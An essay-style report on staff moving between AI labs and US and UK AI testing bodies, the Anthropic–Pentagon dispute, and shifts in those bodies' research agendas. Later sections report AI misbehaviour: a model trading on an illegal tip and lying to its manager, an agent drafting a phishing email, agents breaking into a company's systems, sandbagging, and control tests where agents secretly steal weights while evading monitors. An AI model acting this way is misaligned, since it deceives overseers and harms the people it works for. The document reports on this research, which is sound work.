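In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He kept his government role. According to a note to the Foundation's announcement, as a senior technical adviser at the centre he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

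These terms are strict because they also bar him from tests of OpenAI's rivals. He joined the government in 2024 to design and run model evaluations, so the recusal rules out most of the work he was hired to do. He can still advise the centre on subjects other than the one he knows best.

The appointment added to suspicions that AI companies recruit from government to influence regulation, according to Financial News (2026), a South Korean outlet. OpenAI probably saw some benefit in having a respected government adviser on its board. But Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

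He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these numbers subjective. He argued that AI systems may soon do all of AI research, with each improvement speeding up the next. He also argued that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which could motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. So after more than two years at a centre that concentrated on national security, he still did not worry mainly about misuse. He wrote that he "now" believed the danger was close, but he attributed this change of view to faster progress and the difficulty of alignment, and mentioned nothing he had learned in government.

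### Ten million dollars a year

The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. In March 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million to establish the centre, so its funding has apparently not grown while AI models have become far more capable. At a hypothetical $250,000 a year per person, including benefits and office space, the entire budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. McAleese's 2025 headcounts for the two bodies are in nearly the same proportion as their budgets, although the US count was probably too low.

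Each departure does more damage when the staff is small. When Irving and several colleagues left the UK institute's alignment work in 2026, more than 100 technical staff remained across the organisation, but the same number of departures could empty an American team. The Associated Press reported that the centre had lost staff and stopped publishing its research, which makes it harder for potential recruits to learn about its work.

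Some Republicans in Congress support the centre. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina praised the research of its "informed experts" as good for American competitiveness. He sent copies to the White House chief of staff, the director of the NSA, Lutnick and others (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). Representative Jay Obernolte of California has called for a law to make the centre a permanent part of NIST. Such a law would prevent a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre, but it wouldn't by itself stop the White House from choosing or rejecting a director. Outside Congress, OpenAI has asked for more money for the centre.

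### Reporting to the White House

The centre's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office after these changes of leader, when the centre had no permanent head to argue for or against the request. The Associated Press (AP) relied on two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

Critics fear that the arrangement could politicise judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The White House might press staff to soften a finding that would embarrass a favoured company. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to run such institutions in the public interest. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

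Both could easily happen. The White House left the centre out of its own cybersecurity programme in July, so the centre would probably gain from better access. But the president can't give it a larger budget without Congress. The informality is also a problem, because outsiders can't tell what the White House asks for or whether staff feel free to refuse. If the White House formally took over the centre, Congress could read and question the order. So far nobody has produced evidence that White House requests have altered a finding.

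A month earlier, Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported on 5 October that Clayton would lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force also coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry. If the 120 days began when Trump announced it, the report is due at the start of February 2027. Trump has commissioned a separate report on risks from his council of science advisers.

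The centre remains part of NIST, and the two events don't show that the intelligence agencies are absorbing it. The Associated Press did not name the White House office, which may have nothing to do with Clayton. The centre's staff have also worked with the NSA since 2024 through the joint testing group. If they do end up answering to Clayton's task force, the main change will be in who chooses the questions, and no researcher will have moved to an intelligence agency.

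The British government also moved its testing body closer to the head of government in 2026, when it publicly and formally transferred the UK institute to the Cabinet Office. The institute had a permanent director within weeks.

### Hiring from a company the government is fighting

Any testing body that hires from the labs will employ people who once worked for the companies it tests. It can manage these conflicts of interest with recusals and rules on shares. This becomes much harder if people treat a former employer as a mark of political loyalty, because selling shares doesn't change where a researcher used to work.

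McAleese estimates that Anthropic had 40 of the 85 technical safety staff at the three best-known labs in 2025. A government that refused to hire anyone from Anthropic would exclude nearly half of that group.

The case may also deter researchers at other labs, who can't know which company the government will be in dispute with in two years. They take a bigger risk than academics on loan, who can return to their university jobs. Anyone thinking of taking the director's job after April 2026 would have to consider that the White House might object in the first week. No one has published figures on applications, so the size of this effect is unknown.

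Burns's removal has a reasonable argument behind it, because a director can't easily withdraw from decisions about one of the most important companies the centre tests, particularly while the government is in court with it. But a department worried about this could have asked about his shares, imposed a waiting period or given him a technical post below the director, and neither public account mentions any such step. The centre has also accepted a closer tie, since Christiano remains an adviser while sitting on the board of OpenAI's parent. An adviser has much less power than a director, but Christiano's current role at one lab led to a recusal, while Burns was apparently dismissed over a past job at another.

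British governments have been more relaxed about people's pasts. A Labour government kept on Jade Leung, who had come from OpenAI under the Conservatives, and made Rishi Sunak's former adviser Henry de Zoete the institute's director. In Matt Clifford's case, the objection was to his holding two jobs at once, not to his past. But Britain has not had a dispute with a lab as bitter as the Pentagon's with Anthropic, and its governments might become less tolerant if it did.

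## Officials and intelligence officers in the AI companies

AI companies hire some former officials, soldiers and intelligence officers for their knowledge of how governments make policy or how foreign spies work. Others help sell AI to the armed forces, and a few help govern the companies. Very few of these recruits are safety researchers. The clearest exception is Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board while still advising the US centre.

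| Person | Government work | Role at the company | Main gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House, then director of the US centre | Staff member, Anthropic | Policy knowledge |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council | Head of national security policy, Anthropic | Policy knowledge |
| Katrina Mulligan | Defense Department | Head of national security partnerships, OpenAI | Defence partnerships |
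| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | Senior counselor, OpenAI | Defence partnerships |
| Aristedes Mahairas | FBI | Global head of corporate security, OpenAI | Protection against spying |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA | Board member, OpenAI | Governance |
| Richard Fontaine | National Security Council, State Department | Trustee, Anthropic | Governance |

### Policy knowledge

Before joining Anthropic, Chhabra coordinated technology and national security policy at the National Security Council, the White House body that brings together the defense, diplomatic and intelligence agencies. He had also written speeches for a defense secretary and been a senior fellow at CSET, according to a biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Someone with this background can often find out which office is drafting a rule and what worries its drafters, which a machine-learning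 researcher would struggle to do.

Anthropic has campaigned for strong export controls on AI chips, a subject Chhabra dealt with at the White House. He may have strengthened the company's position, but Anthropic could just as easily have hired him because he already shared it.

As director of the US centre, Kelly managed safety researchers, though she was not one herself, and learned how the government tests AI models. In August 2024, while she was in charge, the centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their models before release. She could therefore tell Anthropic what government testers look for and where they lack staff.

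Joel Meyer, a former Homeland Security official, runs Anthropic's business with civilian federal agencies and sits on the advisory board of the think tank CSET, according to CSET's *Advisory Board*. Chhabra also has ties to CSET, as do Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan, who both went from there to the White House. People in this small circle can stay in touch even as they change employers several times.

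### Defence partnerships

OpenAI has recruited several people who know how the Pentagon buys technology. Besides Mulligan, it hired Alexis Bonnell in April 2025 from the Air Force Research Laboratory, where she was the first chief information officer (DefenseScoop, *Former AFRL CIO, director of digital capabilities joins OpenAI*, 2025).

Driscoll is the most senior of these recruits. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that he would fill a new post, Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. He will advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, focusing particularly on US allies. He will also help OpenAI's teams understand what national security institutions need.

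Driscoll had resigned from the Pentagon only two months before OpenAI hired him. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, described the appointment as part of OpenAI's shift of resources towards defence projects. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told her that the job could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. A former Army secretary knows what the Army plans to buy and who will decide. US law restricts former senior officials from lobbying their old departments for at least a year, so Driscoll may at first be more useful advising OpenAI's staff and dealing with allied governments.

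### Protection against spies

A lab's most valuable secret is its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which are stored in very large files. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can try to train away its safeguards. Keeping spies out is therefore part of preventing misuse, even though the people who do this security work know little about machine learning.

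In August 2025, OpenAI hired Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. It has also recruited from the CIA. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises these findings from a Financial Times investigation. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Neither company has published how many people it has hired this way.

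The threat seems real. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more of them. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups might pressure its employees.

These appointments are weak evidence that intelligence officers have changed how the labs think about AI, because a chipmaker facing the same spies would probably hire the same kind of people.

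### Boards, trustees and advisers

OpenAI appointed Nakasone to its board and its new Safety and Security Committee in June 2024. He had led both the NSA and Cyber Command, which runs the US military's operations in computer networks. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) linked the appointment to the company's attempt to convince sceptics that it was doing enough to make its models safe.

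Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of US military policy, argued that OpenAI should not use safety concerns to push the appointment through. It pointed out that OpenAI had created the committee after several senior people left over what they saw as the company's neglect of safety.

The committee deals with both safety and security, which need different expertise. Nakasone knows a great deal about defending networks, but little in his career would help him judge whether a model is deceiving its developers. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, can judge that, as can Christiano, who is now a member, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

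Anthropic, too, has given a former security official some formal power. Fontaine is a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board. According to Anthropic, he has worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board.

Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, formed in August 2025, has less power. Its 11 members include the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. It is meant to help Anthropic find and develop uses for AI in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted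 the council as a way to secure the company's place in a lucrative market. That seems about right, since the council's announced purpose is to expand government use of AI and does not include deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### How they affect safety researchers

Former officials can change safety researchers' work without discussing alignment with them, most directly by bringing in customers. Anthropic sells government agencies Claude Gov, a version of its model that "refuses less" when users ask about sensitive or classified matters, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone has to decide which refusals to relax and check that the model still refuses the requests it should. This is safety work done for the customer, and it presumably takes time the same people could spend on other problems.

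Officials and intelligence officers who join AI companies also change who is consulted. OpenAI's committee overseeing safety practices includes a retired general, so safety staff may have to explain their findings to him. He would immediately see why it matters that a model can break into a corporate network. A theoretical argument that a model might be hiding its goals would probably take longer to explain, so researchers who want a quick decision might present the hacking result first.

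The effect on funding is harder to establish. The labs don't publish what they spend on each kind of safety research, so outsiders can't tell whether money moved from alignment to security after these people arrived. Spending on cyber research would probably have grown without them, because the models became much better at hacking. The clearest evidence would be a contract that a former official helped to win and that required particular tests, but no such case is public.

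A company's choice of customers can also drive staff away. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged people's strong views and promised to keep discussing the issue with employees and others. Kalinowski wasn't a safety researcher, but a safety researcher who shared her objections would also have to decide whether to stay.

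### The Frontier Security Institute

Safety nonprofits have begun hiring from the same places. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) introduced four of the institute's leaders:

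| Person | Role | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Harris | Executive director | 23 years as a naval officer, adviser to the defense secretary on China and technology |
| Jeremy Pelter | Chief operating officer | Nearly two decades in federal service, including as acting commerce secretary |
| Aaron Frank | Director of research | Computational social scientist at RAND |
| Susan Malandrino | Vice-president of communications | Adviser at the international Red Cross federation |

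Frank is the only researcher of the four, and his field is not alignment. Harris has commanded a destroyer and worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, so he can talk to officers and congressional staff as a former colleague. A safety nonprofit founded by machine-learning researchers would struggle to get that kind of access.

The institute's first projects cover the security of advanced models, how military and intelligence staff test and use them, and AI's effects on geopolitical stability. It also aims to help the Pentagon and others "acquire, govern, and utilize" frontier AI. Helping the armed forces acquire AI is an unusual aim for a safety organisation. The case for it is that the military will buy these systems anyway and may use them more safely with good advice. But an organisation that needs officials' trust may become reluctant to tell them not to use a system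 at all. The institute is too new for anyone to know which effect will matter more.

### The norm against military work

Many AI researchers used to think that a responsible company should stay away from military work. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

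Anthropic also moved closer to the military. Federal contractors have used Claude since 2024, and the company won its first direct Pentagon contract in 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but continued to forbid lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

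By February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was presenting military work as a duty. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that AI was of "existential importance" for defending the United States and other democracies. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) He added that Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

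The dates make it unlikely that former officials caused these changes. OpenAI deleted its ban five months before Nakasone joined the board and almost three years before it hired Driscoll. Anthropic was already supplying the government when it formed its advisory council. The companies seem to have decided to serve the armed forces first and then hired people who knew how to do so. These hires may since have helped the work grow, but the main causes were probably money, rivalry with China and models that had become useful to soldiers.

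### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include a term permitting "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Amodei refused on 26 February.

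He defended the company's two exceptions on different grounds. On domestic surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that such weapons might one day be essential, and offered to help the Pentagon with research to make them more reliable.

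Anthropic was not defending the old norm against military work. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to any particular military operation and that, as far as he knew, the two exceptions had not held back the use of its models.

The Pentagon argued that the military needs flexibility and that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses of a product to allow. It also argued that Anthropic's restrictions were themselves dangerous. Emil Michael, an under secretary, explained that someone could subvert the loyalties of Anthropic's models and cause sabotage during an important operation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*.

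On 27 February President Trump announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose the military to spying or sabotage. Amodei had pointed out the day before that no American company had ever received the label. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* valued the lost contract at $200 million.

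Hegseth also said that defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts thought the law did not support this. Meanwhile, the military was reportedly using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in its war with Iran. Amodei promised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the changeover.

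A military has good reason to worry about depending on a supplier that can forbid some uses, especially in a war, but the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. The worry doesn't explain why it needed to keep its contractors from using Claude in their work for it, or why a potential saboteur's product was safe to use for another six months. The Pentagon says it allowed the six months because removing the models at once would have disrupted critical operations.

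OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. The agreement covers classified networks and also contains restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026). OpenAI later amended it and said it now prohibited domestic surveillance, though the Center for AI Safety noted that sceptics found the wording vague enough to allow it.

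### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company challenged him in two courts. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the first case. She found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising it, and had no clear basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

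The second case concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, accepted that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

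Lin found retaliation and the appeals court did not, so the two rulings differ on more than the wording of the laws. The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling removed the wider restrictions.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

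### The limits of hiring former officials

Anthropic had worked hard to build ties with the national security establishment before the dispute, but those ties did not prevent the designation. A former National Security Council official ran its security policy, another sat on its trust, and a former CIA deputy director sat on its advisory council.

Anthropic's choice of former officials may have been part of the problem. The Information reported that the company hired several former Biden staff in 2025, which annoyed Trump officials working on AI. Anthropic then came close to hiring a Republican as its top government relations executive, but called off the appointment and instead promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. Former officials' contacts also lose much of their value when the other party takes power.

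A well-connected Republican might have kept the argument quieter, but would still have had to persuade Hegseth to give up his contract term or Amodei to accept it. Both men had made their positions public, and an adviser had little to offer either of them. OpenAI agreed quickly, but it was also willing to sign terms the Pentagon would accept, so the quick agreement doesn't show that its former officials were better at the job.

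Anthropic's advisers may have helped in private. The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's first announcement, and Amodei described talks with the Pentagon in early March as productive. But Amodei attributed the narrow scope to the law, which requires the least restrictive measure that will protect the supply chain.

Other former national security officials, retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, as did a group of OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. The court accepted the briefs from the former officials and officers on 8 April but refused to suspend the designation the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges were unwilling to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war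 and thought Anthropic's likely financial losses were "relatively contained" by comparison.

Anthropic's new model, Mythos, did more than the former officials to improve the company's relations with the White House. After its introduction, government agencies began testing it for cyber work despite the Pentagon's hostility. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reported that the White House was moving towards letting the company back in because its most advanced models were "too powerful to ignore". But the improvement was limited. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that June, and Hegseth, still hostile, told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company.

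## Effects on threat models and research agendas

The UK institute and the US centre both lost the word "safety" from their names in the first half of 2025. British documents show that the government ended research on bias, added research on crime and kept the research on loss of control. This is a narrower change than security officials taking over the researchers' work and dropping the subjects they cared about most. The US centre's list of subjects was shorter to begin with and changed little under the new name.

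### The UK institute's first priorities

Ministers focused the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park on misuse and loss of control, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*. They gave the institute they launched there a wider remit. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the extreme but most unlikely one, humanity losing control of AI completely.

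*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* set out four areas for early tests: abilities that could help attackers, harms to society (including bias and discrimination), weaknesses in models' safeguards, and loss of control.

The AI Safety Institute did study bias. In an experiment it described in February 2024, researchers asked a language model to recommend careers for invented teenagers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time.

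Its early work on loss of control relied on outside organisations, which supplied three demonstrations for the summit:

- METR told an AI agent to steal a student's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but couldn't finish setting up an account to send it from.
- Apollo Research put a model in charge of a fictional company's investments and gave it an illegal tip. It traded on the tip about 70% of the time and often lied about this to its manager.
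- Redwood Research had a weaker model check a stronger model's code for deliberate security flaws. It missed them about half the time.

The institute acknowledged that these were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust research, but they establish that loss of control and bias were both on the agenda from the beginning.

### What changed in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office (the interior ministry) to study crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. It would also work with the Defence Science and Technology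 Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer had released the weights. In Munich, Kyle had mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had recently surprised the industry.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". In a statement to Parliament, he said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always focused on (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That is fair for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but wrong about bias, which was in the founding paper and in the institute's experiments.

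He was more precise in his letter to Onwurah, writing that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. But the letter doesn't suggest that those programmes would get the institute's access to unreleased models, so the move probably made it harder for government researchers to find bias in a model before its release.

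| Subject | 2023–24 | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the work on harms to society | Dropped |
| Chemical and biological risks | Priority | Priority, with the defence laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | Priority | Priority, with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | No separate team | New team with the Home Office |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Part of the work on harms to society | Separate research area |
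| Effects on jobs, markets and infrastructure | Some study of how people use AI | New research area |
| Loss of control | Priority | Priority, with work on autonomy, control and alignment |

The table also shows that the AI Security Institute kept most of its research on society. *Our Research Agenda*, which describes the institute's work in 2025, includes experiments on whether chatbots can manipulate people and whether users form one-sided emotional bonds with them. The institute also plans to track overreliance on AI and disruption to the labour market. In 2026 it was promoting a large study of AI persuasion that it had published in *Science*. Researchers who joined to study AI's effects on society could have stayed, unless they studied discrimination.

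### Loss-of-control research continued

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, the speech that announced the institute's new name, Kyle defended its research on AI systems that escape control. He warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and had to be avoided at all costs. Press coverage that described the institute as moving "away from safety" could mislead readers into thinking that it had stopped this research.

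The research agenda shows that the work continued in three parts. Researchers on autonomous systems measure whether models have the skills needed to escape control. They built 50 tasks to test whether a model can copy itself across the internet. In one task, an agent has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without alerting another AI system monitoring it.

The same researchers study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. The AI Security Institute planned tests for three forms of it: misbehaving too rarely for a small number of trials to detect, waiting for evidence that testing has ended, and recognising the test and underperforming.

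Control researchers, who try to contain models that might cause harm, built ControlArena, a set of imitations of the systems that AI companies use internally. In each experiment, an agent gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, such as stealing model weights or sabotaging safety research. The researchers test whether monitoring catches the agent doing the harmful task.

Alignment researchers look for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a system will have a property such as honesty if its training has converged. Training has converged when further training would no longer change the result. Such a proof doesn't show that real training will converge, so researchers also need experiments.

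The agenda sets out plans but gives no budget or headcount for any team, and alignment's share of the institute's effort may have fallen as the work on crime and cyberattacks grew. But there is other evidence that alignment research continued. The institute funded outside alignment work through its Alignment Project, and its regular report on AI trends measures two abilities related to loss of control: self-replication and speeding up AI research. In November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

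### The US centre's narrower list

The tests the US centre announced in 2026 focused on the cyber, biological and chemical risks in its remit, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Loss of control isn't on the list, and the remit's emphasis on "demonstrable" risks would have made it hard to add, since for years the main argument for worrying about loss of control concerned systems that didn't exist yet.

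The centre has focused on national security since President Biden's 2023 order, so its renaming in June 2025 changed its stated purpose much more than the subjects it studies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes how the centre and the UK institute looked for security flaws in the two companies' systems, some of which the companies then fixed. NIST presented this work mainly as protecting American companies from malicious hackers, though finding these flaws also protects the public from hijacked models.

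The centre also tests foreign models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists this among the centre's many duties and notes that none of them is set in law. A commerce secretary could therefore end the testing of foreign models, or add work on loss of control, without asking Congress.

The British results show why both governments care about models from abroad. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download an open model and train away its safeguards, so the gap is roughly how long defenders have after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before criminals can use it freely. The gap also measures how far China is behind the United States,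 which interests officials who aren't particularly concerned about safety.

### Irving's spectrum of risks

In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's former chief scientist, explains why some threats are easier than others for a government body to work on. He arranges risks on a spectrum from those present today to those that have yet to appear, and describes how the work changes along it.

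Misuse of AI to make biological weapons is near the "present" end. The labs broadly agree on how it could happen and have built safeguards against it, so testers can attack those safeguards and report whether they fail.

Experts disagree about how plausible loss of control is and what form it would take. When the institute began its control research, no lab had any defences for it to attack, so one team of its researchers invented defences and another tried to beat them. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both introduced systems that review what their AI agents have done, so the testers had real defences to examine.

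Irving called alignment "subtler still". Alignment testers can't simply attack a safeguard, because the question is whether the model would try to cause harm.

His account suggests why security institutions would prefer present risks, though he did not say that they do. For the institute's early tests of criminal misuse, for example, its researchers worked with government partners to write questions such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. They put many versions of each question to a range of models, and another model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. If a model gave many substantial answers, the institute could tell the developer to improve the model's refusals, and could warn the police about the kinds of crime the model would help with.

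The AI Security Institute acknowledged that the method had limits. The tests used single text questions and measured whether a model complied, not whether its advice would have helped a criminal. Still, everyone involved understood what a bad result meant and who had to respond.

The results of a sandbagging test are hard to interpret, because a model that shows no dangerous ability may be harmless or may have detected the test and hidden the ability. No police force is responsible for dealing with the problem, and intelligence agencies have no foreign suspect to watch. An official with a limited budget could therefore take the risk seriously and still fund a test for criminal misuse first.

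The institute's criteria for choosing subjects have the same effect. They give priority to severe harms and threats to national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes worse, and solutions that a government body is well placed to deliver. Alignment theory meets the first two criteria but fits the third less well, since a mathematician can work on it at a university. Irving left the institute to do alignment research at a nonprofit.

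Risks can also move along the spectrum. In 2023 Apollo's test of a dishonest AI trader was set in an invented company, and the AI's behaviour was easy to dismiss as a curiosity. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems. Security officials know how to investigate a break-in, so they may now find loss of control easier to act on than when it was mainly a theory. But alignment research may take years, so it would need to start well before the incidents it is meant to prevent.

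### What Mythos changed

The UK institute became the AI Security Institute almost 14 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026. The US centre dropped "safety" from its name about ten months before the announcement, so Mythos can't be the reason for either decision.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warned that the model was a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement on simulated cyberattacks that require many steps. But it added that cyber skills had already been improving rapidly, and that the institute had tracked them since 2023 with progressively harder tests.

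The institute's estimates show how fast the trend was before Mythos arrived. In November 2025 it thought AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The difference is large over a year:

doubling every 8 months: 2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8 times

doubling every 4.7 months: 2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

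Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. The institute couldn't tell whether this was the start of a new trend or a single jump. Its team already had the tests, so it could report the results quickly. Irving wrote that these got wide attention in the British and other governments. Mythos made the institute's existing cyber research more influential and probably gave it little reason to change direction.

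The effect on Washington was greater because the administration had been more reluctant to restrain AI companies. Companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and officials began to signal interest in stricter controls, as Lawfare described. In May the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from prioritizing rapid innovation. After people close to Silicon Valley objected, the White House settled in June for a voluntary process in which developers would share models before release.

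Some of this might have happened anyway. The administration was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI systems that federal, state and local governments use. One of the two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said work on the plan had begun before the alarm over Mythos. This account comes from a single anonymous source and concerns one proposal, but it fits the British evidence of a trend that testers could foresee. Mythos probably made a slow discussion among specialists urgent for senior officials.

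### Researchers, ministers and capabilities

The agendas changed at several points between 2023 and 2026, and no one cause explains all the changes.

The UK institute's early focus on catastrophic risks owes more to selection than to its recruits' influence, because ministers had chosen misuse and loss of control as priorities before it existed. Recruits also chose an institute that matched their own priorities. Irving joined because he thought governments had a critical part to play in safety, and he would have had little reason to join a body that worked mainly on bias. Researchers may still have influenced ministers before the hiring began, as the heads of the labs apparently did when they met Rishi Sunak in 2023.

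Kyle, the minister, seems to have made the decision to drop research on bias in 2025. He announced it himself, and none of the public documents shows a researcher asking for it. Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ to direct the institute, didn't arrive until that autumn. Security officials had sat on the advisory board since 2023 and might have argued for the change, but they had been there the whole time the institute studied bias.

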